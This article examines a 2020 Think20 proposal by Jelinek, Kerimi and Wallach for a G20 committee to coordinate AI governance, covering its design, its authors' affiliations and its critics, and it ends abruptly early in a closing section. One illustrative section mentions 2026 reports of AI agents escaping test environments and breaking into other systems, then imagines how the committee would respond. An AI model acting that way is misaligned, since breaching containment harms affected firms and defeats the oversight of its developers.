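# Thorsten Jelinek's proposal for a G20 coordinating committee on AI governance

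## Thorsten Jelinek, the G20 and the Think20

In 2020 the policy researcher Thorsten Jelinek, with Danil Kerimi and Wendell Wallach, proposed that the Group of 20 (G20), a forum of the world's large economies, set up a permanent committee to coordinate the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). The Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence (CCGAI) would link the governments, international organisations, companies and civil society groups that already work on AI policy and look for gaps and conflicts in the rules they make, but it would have no power to enforce rules.

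Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach made the proposal in *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief for the Think20 (T20), the G20's official engagement group for think tanks. They wrote it in 2020, when Saudi Arabia held the G20 presidency, and also published a version in the journal *AI and Ethics*. Jelinek was then at the Taihe Institute, a think tank in Beijing. Kerimi worked at the World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that organises the annual meeting in Davos. Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, had already called for international coordination of AI governance in a 2019 article with the law professor Gary Marchant. The three thought that ethical principles for AI had multiplied quickly, but that arrangements for cooperating on them had barely begun and would be much harder to achieve.

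### The G20 and its AI principles

The G20 brings together 19 countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. It began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, and heads of state and government have attended since the financial crisis of 2008. It has no founding treaty, headquarters or permanent secretariat. A different member takes the presidency each year, sets the agenda, chairs the meetings and supplies the officials who run them. Because those officials hand over to the next presidency after a year, the G20 has no obvious place for work that needs the same people for five years.

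G20 members decide by consensus, so one determined government can keep a sentence out of a declaration. Their agreements are political promises and are not legally binding. Jelinek and colleagues report that many observers credit this looseness with keeping the G20 going, while critics consider it the group's main limitation. Their proposal faces this problem too, since a permanent committee would need money, staff and the consent of every member.

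The G20 did have a text on AI to build on. Its trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019 and adopted the G20 AI Principles. As Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* lists them, there are five:

- AI should spread the gains of growth widely, and serve sustainable development and people's well-being
- it should respect human values and treat people fairly
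- people should be able to learn how a system works and why it produced a given result
- systems should be robust, secure and safe
- those who build and run them should answer for how they work

The second half consists of recommendations to policymakers on matters such as research, investment, capacity building and international cooperation. In the annex that contains both halves, the G20 (2019) "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a text without endorsing it.

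The G20 drafted little of this itself. The ministers' statement describes the principles as non-binding and drawn from the Recommendation on AI of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that had adopted it a month earlier. The G20 ministers extended the principles to countries outside the OECD, including China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia. A G20 task force on AI still cited them as a commitment in September 2025. But the annex created no body to work out what the principles require in practice, and Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach wanted a committee to do this.

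### How a Think20 brief reaches governments

Outsiders address the G20 through several engagement groups, including the Business 20 for companies, the Civil Society 20 for campaigners and charities, and the Think20 for research institutes. Each year, think tanks in the country holding the G20 presidency organise the Think20. They divide the year's subjects among task forces, researchers submit short policy briefs, and reviewers comment on the briefs before publication. The organisers then condense the main recommendations into a communiqué and give it to the presidency before the leaders' summit.

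The 2020 proposal went through Task Force 5, on the future of multilateralism and global governance, and passed peer review. A disclaimer attributes the proposal's views to its authors alone, not to their employers or the Think20 secretariat. Governments do not have to act on a communiqué, or even reply to it.

Jelinek's biographies differ slightly in how they describe the reach of his work. The ITU's *Dr. Thorsten Jelinek*, a speaker's biography from the UN's telecommunications agency for an event in November 2022, says his briefs "have been considered" in Think20 communiqués. The 2024 profile *Thorsten Jelinek*, from the Group on Earth Observations, an intergovernmental body that shares environmental data, puts it more strongly, saying the 2020 brief "was part of" the communiqué presented at the leaders' summit. A newer profile from the same group uses "contributed to" instead. All three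 descriptions are consistent with think tanks taking up the idea in their own document and leaders receiving it, which falls well short of a decision by the G20.

### Regime complex, polycentric governance, metagovernance

Jelinek and his co-authors borrow their vocabulary from the study of international institutions, and the argument is hard to follow without it.

A *regime complex* is a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single authority above them. For example, when a family flies abroad with a dog, the airline sets rules about crates, the veterinary authority at home issues the papers, and customs officers apply the destination country's rules on vaccination. Some of these requirements overlap, some may clash, and there is no overall authority the family can appeal to.

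*Polycentric governance* means governance by many independent decision-making centres that adjust to one another. For example, each school in a town might set its own rule about mobile phones. Head teachers watch how neighbouring schools fare, copy what works and drop what does not. The town ends up with a workable set of rules that no one designed as a whole.

*Metagovernance* means coordinating bodies that already govern, rather than making rules in their place. For example, when six clubs share a sports hall, a committee can keep the calendar and get two clubs to talk when both want Tuesday evening, while each club still runs its own training, picks its own teams and decides how to play.

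The political scientist Joseph Nye applied the term "regime complex" to cyberspace in 2014, and Jelinek and colleagues argue that AI adds to a complex that was already badly fragmented. They grant that polycentric arrangements have clear advantages, because regional and local bodies notice a wide range of problems and fit their solutions to local needs. But they worry that in the current political climate, if governments turn away from international cooperation, the separate centres will stop adjusting to one another and even good local rules will lose their effect. They conclude that the system needs a "metagovernor" and that the G20 should fill that role. The weak step in their argument is the claim that fragmentation leads to failure. They support it by citing theorists of international relations, but give no example of an AI rule that failed because it lacked a coordinator. There may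 have been no such example to give, since few binding AI rules existed anywhere in 2020.

### Jelinek's career

Jelinek has a diploma in business information systems from the Berlin University of Applied Sciences, a master's degree in organisational and social psychology from the London School of Economics, and a doctorate in social and political sciences from Cambridge. The Group on Earth Observations lists industry jobs at Siemens, Airbus (also under its earlier name, EADS), McKinsey, Bertelsmann, Huawei and ZTE. The published biographies give no years for the degrees or these jobs.

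Of Jelinek's past jobs, those with Huawei and ZTE are the most clearly relevant to his later subject. Both companies are Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment, and the United States and several European governments have restricted their role in 5G mobile networks on security grounds. Jelinek has spoken at the European Parliament on 5G and on relations between China and the West, and has travelled to China with German government delegations. He has worked for companies on both sides of the technological divide that he warns about in his 2023 book, *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. That work is probably both useful experience and an interest to keep in mind when reading him.

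He was next an associate director at the World Economic Forum. The dates of this post are not public either, but the Hertie School places it before his time at Taihe. By October 2018 he was director of Taihe Institute Europe, according to the Humpty Dumpty Institute (2018), a New York organisation that ran exchanges with Taihe. He spoke and moderated roundtables on infrastructure and digital governance at China's Belt and Road Forums in Beijing in 2017, 2019 and 2023. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2024) still introduced him as director of Taihe's European centre in an April 2024 report, in which he urged the United States and China to move from rivalry to reciprocity in AI.

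He cannot still hold that post, because Chinese authorities closed the institute in September 2025. Neither the newer profile from the Group on Earth Observations, which lists papers from 2026, nor Wermuth Asset Management's *Our People* mentions Taihe or gives a date for his departure, so he may have left before the closure or because of it.

Jelinek was a visiting scholar at the Hertie School, a public policy university in Berlin, by June 2023 and a research fellow at its digital governance centre by 2024. By 2024 he also had a visiting professorship in Beijing with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research body, at its Aerospace Information Research Institute. He is no longer at Taihe but still holds both academic positions, and is now a managing director at Wermuth, a Berlin investment firm, where he works on sustainable technologies and AI.

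### The Taihe Institute

Taihe was founded in 2013. The World Economic Forum's *Taihe Institute* describes a think tank with about 100 experts, research centres in the United States and Germany, and interests ranging from economics and law to military affairs and public diplomacy. This description reads like the institute's own. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), which monitors human rights and the rule of law in China for the US Congress, is much more critical. According to its *China Monitor #4* (2026), Taihe was legally a nongovernmental social organisation, but its founder, Gao Yichen, was a former vice minister of state security. The CECC holds that such institutes have "severely limited independence" and must ultimately serve the Communist Party.

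Gao's fall seems to have brought the institute down. The Party expelled him in January 2026. *Former security official expelled from Party for serious violations* (Cui, 2026), a report in the state newspaper *China Daily*, relays the official findings that he had taken large bribes and used his influence to help others with company listings and land transfers. The report does not mention Taihe. The commission links the two events because it thinks that patrons like Gao gave Taihe its prestige and room for manoeuvre, and that Taihe lost its protection when he fell.

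Who paid for Taihe is unclear. Neither the World Economic Forum nor the commission names a funder.

Jelinek's affiliation with Taihe is a reason to check the 2020 proposal for a tilt towards Chinese positions, but it does not settle whether the argument is sound. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that specialises in China, finds that even private Chinese think tanks work within strict red lines and under rules that reward the party-state's research priorities. Taihe's output included a 2021 report, written with another think tank, that blamed the United States for the global spread of COVID-19. A call for great powers to cooperate on AI, with China as an equal, would have caused Taihe no trouble in Beijing. But the brief discloses no tie to Taihe for two of its three authors, and it does not read like propaganda. Jelinek and colleagues list among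 the long-term risks of AI the danger that "authoritarian states could slide into totalitarian regimes". Even the CECC acknowledges that Taihe had operated with some independence before the closure.

### Data cooperatives and later work

Jelinek kept writing for the Think20 after 2020. For Italy's presidency in 2021 he worked with Michael Bühler, a professor of construction management at HTWG Konstanz, on a brief about infrastructure technology and shared data spaces. The larger piece came in June 2023, under India's presidency: Bühler, Calzada and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Digital Federation Platforms and Data Cooperatives to Empower SMEs*, a brief with fifteen authors, among them Igor Calzada of Cardiff University, Isabel Cane of the OECD and Jelinek. (The Indian edition lists him under the Hertie School, while Bühler and colleagues, as republished by the Global Solutions Initiative,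 have him at Taihe.)

Bühler and colleagues start with the problem of concentration. A digital platform becomes more useful as more people join it, and the cost of serving each user falls as it grows, so the largest platform tends to pull further ahead. It also accumulates data and skills. Small firms then rent access to a market that their own transactions helped to build. In the view of Bühler and colleagues, this leads to fewer new businesses and jobs, especially in local communities that depend on small and medium enterprises (SMEs).

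Their remedy is the data cooperative, whose members pool data and decide together who may use it and on what terms, much as dairy farmers jointly own a creamery instead of each selling milk to a single buyer. A small cooperative on its own, however, has little data and little influence. The digital federation platform seems to address this by using common technical standards to let separate organisations exchange data while each keeps control of its own. They thus gain some of the advantages of size without a single central owner.

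They ask the G20 to support setting up such cooperatives, so that firms can exchange data on their own terms. A manuscript version, Bühler, Calzada and colleagues' *Equitable Digital Transformation* (2023), is subtitled "A Strategic Roadmap for the G20". The idea goes back to the 2020 brief, which ended with a call for the G20 to help manage essential digital resources as commons and a reference to Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied how communities manage shared pastures and fisheries. Jelinek also has a practical stake in the idea, having helped to found Bauform eG through a company called GemeinWerk. The Group on Earth Observations calls Bauform the first digital cooperative in Germany's construction industry.

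His more recent work is further from diplomacy. In *The Post-Turing Condition*, Jelinek, Glauner and colleagues (2026) argue that the main risk from AI is that machines "become social without humans", rather than that they become conscious. On this account, people make meaning together by attending to the same thing and being able to disagree about it. Today's language models only rearrange the products of that process, but future agents with their own senses and viewpoints might settle on interpretations among themselves and leave people out. The proposed safeguard, "Quadrangulation", is a design principle under which agents may not treat an interpretation as complete unless humans can still contest it. Jelinek and colleagues offer this as a conceptual framework, without an experiment or a technical design, so how engineers would build this requirement into a system remains open.

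## How the coordinating committee would work

The 2020 proposal was published as a Think20 brief for G20 governments and as an article in *AI and Ethics*. The article has a slightly longer title, which begins "Policy brief: the creation of". It lists its authors as Jelinek, Wallach and Kerimi, while the brief lists them alphabetically. The article's order is probably the better guide to who contributed what, because Wallach had worked on the core idea since at least 2015.

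### Why AI would need a coordinator

Jelinek and colleagues start with three problems. First, AI is a set of technologies whose risks differ between industries and countries, and ordinary regulation can't match that variety or the speed of change. Second, countries and companies are competing for leadership in AI, which encourages innovation but weakens responsibility and concentrates resources in a few hands. Third, differences in culture, interests and political systems lead governments to write conflicting rules, which adds to the tension between them.

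No country can contain such risks alone, and the many bodies that work on them are increasingly disconnected. The proposal therefore calls for a single coordinator to keep these bodies in touch with one another.

The committee would help most with conflicting rules, since two governments may well gain from a place to compare their laws. It would help less with the variety of AI's risks, because someone who understands medical devices would still have to write the rules for medical AI, and the committee could only pass on what others have tried. It would help even less with the race for leadership, unless the competitors would all rather slow down and only need a place to agree on it.

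### What the proposal takes from Wallach and Marchant

The complaint about slow regulation comes from *Toward the agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics* (Wallach and Marchant, 2019), which the Think20 brief cites as its model. The article describes a "pacing problem" in which the procedures and safeguards lawmakers must follow take so long that rules for a fast-moving technology arrive late or already obsolete, resulting in "no regulation or bad regulation".

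Their remedy dates from 2015, when they proposed a "governance coordination committee" for each emerging technology in *Coordinating Technology Governance*, an article for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. They compared the committee to an orchestra conductor, who plays no instrument but keeps the players together. Their main example was nanotechnology in the United States, where federal agencies, campaign groups, universities and standards bodies had worked separately on the same questions and produced more than a dozen voluntary schemes. A coordination committee would list such efforts, find the gaps and overlaps, and bring the parties together. It would look first to "soft law", meaning codes of conduct, standards and other commitments that governments cannot enforce directly, and turn to legislation only where soft law was not enough. It would also have to avoid taking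 over existing regulators' authority.

Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, extended the idea to the international level by proposing a global committee for AI and robotics alongside national or regional ones. The global committee would collect information in one place, warn of new problems and score governance programmes against their stated goals.

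The 2020 proposal keeps most of this but changes the host. Wallach and Marchant had expected their global committee to begin inside the United Nations or as a new nongovernmental organisation, whereas the CCGAI would belong to the G20 and have heads of government at the top. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) counts governance coordinating committees among the decentralised options. Jelinek and colleagues cite that paper but call their own committee a form of centralisation and consider it necessary. Both descriptions seem fair, since the committee would leave rule-making to others but centralise the overview and much of the agenda.

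The Think20 brief leaves out the most practical part of the 2018 paper, how to give soft law some force. Wallach and Marchant point out that the US Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that break their public promises, because doing so deceives consumers. Courts can treat an accepted private standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Insurers can refuse cover to companies that ignore a code of conduct, large buyers can demand certified products, and research funders and journals can set similar conditions. A coordinating committee would bring these groups together and promote the standards they rely on, but the 2020 design doesn't assign this job to anyone.

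### The four features

Jelinek and colleagues give the committee four institutional features. One is *comprehensive coordination*. The committee would set up permanent links with the G20's own task forces and engagement groups, and with outside organisations that already deal with AI and cyberspace. It would settle who does what, and might also lay the groundwork for international agreements and treaties. Jelinek and colleagues also want the committee to "delegate" responsibilities and decision-making, but this overstates what it could do. National regulators hold their powers under national law, so the committee would have no such powers to delegate.

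*Accountable procedures* govern how the committee reaches decisions. The committee handles members' proposals and disagreements under published rules and gives reasons for the result. If members cannot reach consensus, a set procedure lets them tolerate the disagreement and keep debating, in the hope that their views converge. Jelinek and colleagues also want to keep some informality, but they do not say which conversations could stay informal, an omission that will matter to people outside the committee.

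For *strategic foresight*, the committee would gather information about new AI systems, their uses and the policies that apply to them. It would keep an up-to-date list of threats and compare existing rules to identify where they agree, conflict or leave gaps. It would then issue early warnings, suggest ways to reduce the risks, and store the findings in the G20 Repository of Digital Policies, which dates from Argentina's presidency in 2018. The committee "would not promulgate new governance instruments", only support those that others have issued or proposed. This is in tension with its possible work on treaties. The most likely reading is that the committee may prepare and negotiate a text but only governments can adopt it.

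The committee would also turn its foresight on itself, using six criteria for which Jelinek and colleagues cite a 2010 paper on climate institutions by Robert Keohane and David Victor. They give the six as bare words, so the explanations here are only the ordinary meanings:

- coherence: whether the various rules fit together
- accountability: whether those who decide have to answer for it
- effectiveness: whether the risks actually shrink
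- determinacy: whether people can tell what a rule requires
- sustainability: whether the arrangements last
- epistemic quality: whether they rest on sound knowledge

The proposal provides no scale for these criteria and no outside assessor, so the committee would assess its own work. Effectiveness matters most and would be the hardest to judge. If two countries aligned their rules after a year of meetings, it would be difficult to know whether they would have done so anyway.

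*Public consultation* would bring in people who have no seat at the G20, especially civil society groups, small countries and poorly served communities. A separate secretariat would take up their feedback and include them in official policy discussions, on the principle of fair access for all and privileged access for none. The committee would also work with the United Nations, which already has strong links with civil society. These groups would have a voice, but Jelinek and colleagues don't mention giving them a vote or requiring governments to reply. A separate secretariat could protect critics from pressure, but governments could also use it to keep critics at a distance.

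### The six organs

The CCGAI would have six parts, including a top body also called the coordinating committee. This committee would be permanent, with a charter and co-chairs who change every year, and would bring together heads of state and government and "key non-state representatives". Its members would first agree on the charter, then set common objectives, seek consensus, make recommendations and approve plans. Jelinek and colleagues do not say whether the country with the G20 presidency would supply a co-chair, or whether a company or charity could.

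Heads of government have very little time for committee work, so most of it would fall to the other five organs. The Think20 brief gives little more than their names, which probably come from a plan to strengthen the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-convened meeting on internet policy. The forum's *IGF and Core UN Agendas* lists this plan, "Internet Governance Forum Plus", as one of three models that a UN panel on digital cooperation suggested for closing gaps between countries. Jelinek and colleagues do not cite the forum's outline of the plan, but it has four bodies whose names match those in the G20 proposal almost exactly, and it gives each body a task.

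| Organ | In the 2020 proposal | In IGF Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating committee | Sets objectives, makes recommendations, agrees plans | No counterpart |
| Advisory group | Name only | Prepares annual meetings and chooses each year's policy issues |
| Working group | Name only | No counterpart |
| Cooperation accelerator | Name only | Helps existing organisations cooperate on specific issues |
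| Policy incubator | Name only | Examines and develops policies and norms for public discussion and adoption |
| Observatory | Has "foresight and help desk capacity" | Keeps an overview of digital policy, coordinates training and helps those who ask |

Other international organisations would take on some of the topics, while the CCGAI remained "the primary coordinating body". Those organisations would have to accept that ranking, but the proposal does not explain why they would.

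### Risks and agenda

Before members can coordinate, they have to agree on what AI is, who makes up the AI industry and what the risks are. Jelinek and colleagues concentrate on the risks, which they sort into two classes.

Direct threats are harms that people experience in a particular domain. Most of the examples are about cybersecurity. AI makes existing attacks more common and better targeted, and it makes new ones possible, including attacks with physical effects. Direct threats also include accidents, which attackers may learn to exploit.

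Structural imbalances build up more slowly and are harder to anticipate, but Jelinek and colleagues expect them to spread much further. They include mass job losses and the loss of skills, especially in low- and middle-income countries, as well as damage to privacy and dignity, weaker democratic institutions and worse relations between states. Lethal autonomous weapons fit less neatly in this category because they are a direct threat, but the paper includes them on the grounds that easy access to them makes lasting conflicts between unequal opponents more likely.

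From these risks the three derive seven themes for the committee's agenda:

- digital sovereignty, and how to balance it with cooperation between countries
- an inclusive digital economy, with a fair transition for workers
- market power imbalances
- international security, including possible conventions on offensive cyber technology
- system failures and the exploitation of engineering flaws
- AI for the common good, in areas such as health, energy and food
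- the coordination architecture itself, because failed governance is also a risk

Despite its name, the agenda item on "market power imbalances" covers help for developing countries and underserved communities, rather than ways to deal with dominant technology companies. The agenda does not clearly address the concentration of AI resources, which Jelinek and colleagues identify as a problem.

The proposal includes security in the committee's work, although the G20 generally leaves it to others. Governments already treat AI security as a matter of national security and critical infrastructure protection, and if each handles it alone, their rules will probably diverge further. More basically, a committee that excluded security would have to ignore nearly everything in the class of direct threats.

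### The coordinating forum

Jelinek and colleagues realise that their proposal might fail if G20 members were asked for consent and money at once, so they propose the Coordinating Forum for the Governance of AI (CFGAI) as a first step. It would need no reform of the G20. Governments and other major stakeholders would meet voluntarily but regularly to discuss the risks and themes above and the design of the later committee, and would follow up with joint declarations and tasks. They could try out the new arrangements before anyone had to commit to them.

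However, the plan includes no trigger for moving from the forum to the committee. A government that doesn't want the committee could attend the forum for years and cite it as proof that no further step is needed.

Wallach and Marchant had also wanted a forerunner, a global congress that would draft preliminary guidelines on AI systems whose workings nobody can fully explain. The guidelines would cover what tests a risky system must pass before release and where no one should use such a system. Wallach and others planned the congress for Prague in April 2020, postponed it because of the pandemic and began a series of online talks in March 2021 instead. In Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021), a transcript of the first session, one organiser calls the effort "virtually all-volunteer". The CFGAI would carry the G20's name, which might attract ministers, but it has no comparable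 first task.

### An illustration: AI agents that break out of a test

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had left test environments and broken into other systems. Suppose a company's agents do this and break into the systems of a logistics firm in another G20 country. This example is not from the proposal, and the tasks it gives most of the organs come from IGF Plus.

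The observatory would take up the case first, if somebody reported it. The proposal does not require companies or governments to report incidents, so a lot would depend on whether the company was willing to disclose it. Once informed, the observatory could warn the other members, and its help desk could tell the logistics firm's government which agency to contact in the company's home country.

The advisory group would put the incident on the year's agenda, and the working group would compare the two countries' laws. It might find that the home country regulates AI products on the market but not tests inside a company, while the other country's computer crime law applies only where a person intended the break-in. Neither law would cover the incident, though each could be sensible on its own. The committee could be useful here because neither government would easily see the whole gap alone.

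Next, the cooperation accelerator would bring together the two governments' cybersecurity agencies, the company and the organisations that write technical standards. The policy incubator could turn their discussions into a draft. The draft might ask companies to notify an affected country within a fixed number of hours, and to meet a minimum standard of containment before testing agents that can hack. Civil society groups and countries outside the G20 would comment through the consultation secretariat. If the logistics firm had been in one of those countries, this would be its government's main way to take part.

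The draft would then go to the top committee, which could only recommend it. If the home government objected, there would be no consensus, and members would use the procedure for tolerating disagreement. The committee could never inspect the company's laboratory, demand its records, stop the tests or order compensation. National regulators, prosecutors and courts would keep those powers, as far as national law provides them. Either government could also withhold the details on national security grounds, leaving the observatory little to analyse.

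A recommendation might still gain some force indirectly, in ways Wallach and Marchant described in 2018. If the company had publicly promised to follow the containment standard and then ignored it, a consumer protection agency might be able to act against it for deception. Its insurer could also make compliance a condition of cover. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen later argued in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* that governments are moving too slowly towards enforceable international law on AI, and that soft law has to serve as a lever in the meantime.

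The CCGAI would probably be slow, because it would start with the whole G20 and seven broad themes. *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021), a study of how to build institutions for AI governance, treats the G20 proposal as one of several plans for a "coordinator". Stix warns that such a body takes longer to reach a common understanding as its membership grows, and reacts more slowly as it takes on more subjects.

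### Money, staff and sanctions

Jelinek and colleagues acknowledge that the committee would need additional resources, but they don't give a budget or say who would pay for it. In 2018, Wallach and Marchant had asked who would fund a coordinating committee, how many staff it would have and who would hire them. They left the answers to negotiation, and the questions were still open two years later.

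Funding affects who trusts such a body. The closest precedent that Marchant and Wallach found in their Issues in Science and Technology article was the International Council on Nanotechnology, which got most of its money from fees of $50,000 a year from each industry member. Some campaign groups were reluctant to take part for that reason. The CCGAI could have the same problem if AI companies funded it. If governments funded it, the largest contributors would probably expect more say over the agenda.

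Staffing is just as political. Stix notes that founding countries often expect a share of the posts in an international institution, whether or not their candidates have the right expertise, and that the first members can gain a lasting advantage by setting its early direction. An observatory would struggle to judge AI companies' technical claims if many of its staff were chosen for their nationality rather than their expertise.

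The Think20 brief contains no procedure for deciding who the "key non-state representatives" would be. In the Carnegie Council transcript, Wallach criticises a "patronizing inclusivity where those in power decide who speaks for the rest of humanity" and mentions proposals for stakeholder groups to elect their own representatives. Elections would take the choice away from the G20 governments, but someone would still have to define the groups and decide who may vote in them. Wallach also calls the United Nations the correct place for full engagement of the world community, although existing UN structures have often hampered effective governance.

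The proposal's demand for "sanctionable" procedures is hard to interpret because the committee would have no direct powers of enforcement. The term probably refers to penalties for members who break the committee's own rules, for example by withholding information they had agreed to share, rather than penalties for companies that build dangerous AI. The committee could criticise such members publicly or deny them a turn as co-chair. But if these penalties required consensus, the member at fault could block them.

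## Is the G20 the right place, and what has it done since 2020?

Jelinek and colleagues say little about why the G20 should be the host, beyond calling it "the obvious institution" because of its influence on how countries coordinate policy. The fuller case for the G20 is its membership. In 2020 China did not belong to the G7 or the OECD. It belonged to the United Nations, but work on AI there was split among agencies for telecommunications, labour, culture and other subjects, and any general agreement would have involved 193 governments. The G20 brings together the leaders of the United States, China, Europe, India, Brazil and other large economies. According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's overview, *G20 and Artificial Intelligence*, G20 members account for 85% of the world's economic output and more than 75% of its trade.

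This helps with decisions that only leaders can make, such as a mutual promise between Washington and Beijing. But most of the CCGAI's work, such as comparing laws and keeping a list of threats, would take officials with time and expertise, and it is less clear why they would need national leaders above them. The best reason is probably that other organisations would more readily accept a coordinator if leaders had set it up.

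The G20 also has no headquarters, which makes it an odd home for a permanent body, but it has created one before. In April 2009 its leaders turned the Financial Stability Forum, a ten-year-old meeting of finance officials, into the Financial Stability Board, with a charter, more members and a secretariat in Basel. The Board looks for risks to the financial system and coordinates the bodies that write financial standards, but it cannot force countries to comply. Jelinek and colleagues want something similar for AI, also starting with a forum, although they don't mention this precedent. The G20 created the Board during a banking crisis, and nothing comparable has pushed it to act on AI.

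### What centralisation gains and costs

Jelinek and colleagues consider some centralisation necessary. Cihon, Maas and Kemp are more cautious in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, which draws lessons from trade, the environment and other fields.

A central body has more political weight. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Without such a body, one agreement can undo the work of another. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons as a substitute for older chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to correct the mistake. An example like this would have helped the 2020 brief, but it also shows the limits of coordination. Governments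 listed the same gases in the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1997, so they knew about the conflict long before they ended it.

Centralisation can also save money, since one secretariat costs less than several. Small countries and charities can take part more easily when there is one set of meetings to attend instead of ten.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp counter that large institutions are slow. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Central bodies can also be brittle, because lobbyists need to capture only one institution, and if it fails to adapt, it may block better efforts. Wide membership also tends to produce shallow agreements. For example, negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change removed most legal obligations so that the United States could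 join without a Senate vote.

The CCGAI would avoid some of the delay, since it has fewer members than the WTO and would mainly support rules that others write. But its agreements could still be shallow. It would decide by consensus and have no enforcement powers, so members could commit only to what the most reluctant of them would accept. Jelinek and colleagues reply that debate may bring views closer over time, which is possible but slow.

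Fragmentation also lets governments and companies choose the venue that suits them, a practice known as forum shopping. A central body might stop this, but forum shopping isn't always harmful. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, so the panel's supporters took the idea to the OECD, and the panel began work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). If the G7 had been the only venue, the American veto might have ended the plan.

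Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They recommend monitoring whether existing institutions conflict, cooperate and fill gaps on their own before centralising further. They also suggest that the real problem may be geopolitical, in which case a new structure would only give the same rivals another place to disagree. Jelinek and colleagues have no good answer to this, since they describe great-power competition as both a reason for the committee and an obstacle to it.

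### Leaving the work to existing bodies

Much of the cooperation on AI was already forming around the OECD. The G20 had taken its AI principles from the OECD, the GPAI had placed its secretariat there, and in February 2020 the OECD had opened a public observatory of AI policies. The Saudi G20 presidency, to which the Think20 addressed the brief, also depended on the OECD. Its *Summary of Discussions from the G20 AI Dialogue in 2020* credits the OECD with three background papers for talks on AI in the pandemic, health and education. The OECD's *Examples of AI* (2020), a review of national policies, found that few of them focused mainly on security, safety or accountability. Jelinek and colleagues wanted their observatory to find such gaps, which the OECD was already doing for the G20 that year.

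Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, make the most developed case for working with existing institutions. They describe the present arrangements as a weak regime complex, in which institutions have some links but mostly work separately. It stays weak because governments see AI as a source of economic and military advantage and so distrust one another, and because the international institutions that might reduce this distrust are slow to change and have overlapping mandates. Agreement on principles hides the differences between governments. All G20 members support fairness in AI, for example, but the EU was moving to ban facial recognition on those grounds while China permitted systems that recognise ethnicity, in the name of social stability.

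Roberts and colleagues would strengthen the complex by aligning its institutions' targets, improving how they share information, building partnerships between them and creating ways to resolve conflicts. The CCGAI would have much the same tasks, but Roberts and colleagues think that new institutions should generally come second to strengthening existing ones, because they could divide authority further and would be hard to create in the current political climate. They point to climate policy, where decades of bargaining over a central agreement led to the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009, and governments then turned to encouraging action at many levels. They grant that AI involves more rivalry between states, so the parallel may not hold.

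Roberts and colleagues still see a role for the G20. The OECD has the expertise but is mostly a European body, so some countries may ignore its work. The G20 could give that work wider legitimacy by delegating specific projects to the OECD, as it has done with international tax policy. This seems more practical than creating the six organs of the CCGAI, since the OECD already has staff and a budget. Delegation would still need the consent of the G20's members, and Roberts and colleagues doubt that they would give it. China prefers to work through the United Nations.

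### Countries outside the room

A group of large economies will tend to coordinate in its own interest. Stix grants that a coordinator can offer fairly neutral ground for discussion, but it amplifies only what its members have in common. Members may make choices about AI that harm non-member countries, and those with the most resources are likely to shape the group's shared position. Stix classifies types of institution and does not test whether the CCGAI would work.

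Nanjira Sambuli, who co-chaired the 2021 online session of Wallach's congress on AI governance, raised the same concern. She asked participants to consider "whose experiences and worldviews" shape the rules, according to the Carnegie Council transcript.

The G20 excludes fewer countries than it did in 2020. Since the African Union joined in 2023, about half of the UN's 193 members have been represented, either directly or through a regional bloc. Most of Latin America and much of Asia are still unrepresented. To address this, the brief proposes a consultation secretariat, which would let outsiders give their views but not vote.

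Some people who care most about exclusion have still turned to the G20. In *Why the G20 Should Lead Multilateral Reform for Inclusive Responsible AI Governance*, a Think20 brief for India's presidency, Ahmed, Tobing and Soliman (2023) object that current AI governance ignores the realities of poorer countries and ask the G20 to lead reform. They presumably think a forum that includes India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa is a better place to start than the G7.

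### The obstacles Jelinek and colleagues expected

Jelinek and colleagues expected great powers to resist their proposal for fear of losing influence, and expected nationalism and populism to strengthen this resistance. They noted that the G20 has long resisted reforming itself. They also thought the Business 20 might object, because large firms have privileged and informal access to the G20 and would want to keep it.

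Jelinek and his co-authors placed their hope in the middle powers, countries with real influence but too little to get their way alone. These countries gain from common rules, so they have a strong interest in a committee. Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa held the G20 presidency in turn from 2022 to 2025, and each could set the agenda for a year. This was a fairly good test of the idea and the middle powers' best chance to create the CCGAI. All four put AI on the agenda, but none created the committee or the forum, though perhaps no one asked them to.

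### From Riyadh to Johannesburg

Jelinek's profiles do not specify which recommendation in the 2020 Think20 communiqué came from the brief. *Managing the transition to a multi-stakeholder artificial intelligence governance* (2020), an Elcano Royal Institute brief for the same Think20, offered a roadmap for putting AI regulation into practice, so a general call for better AI governance could have come from either brief.

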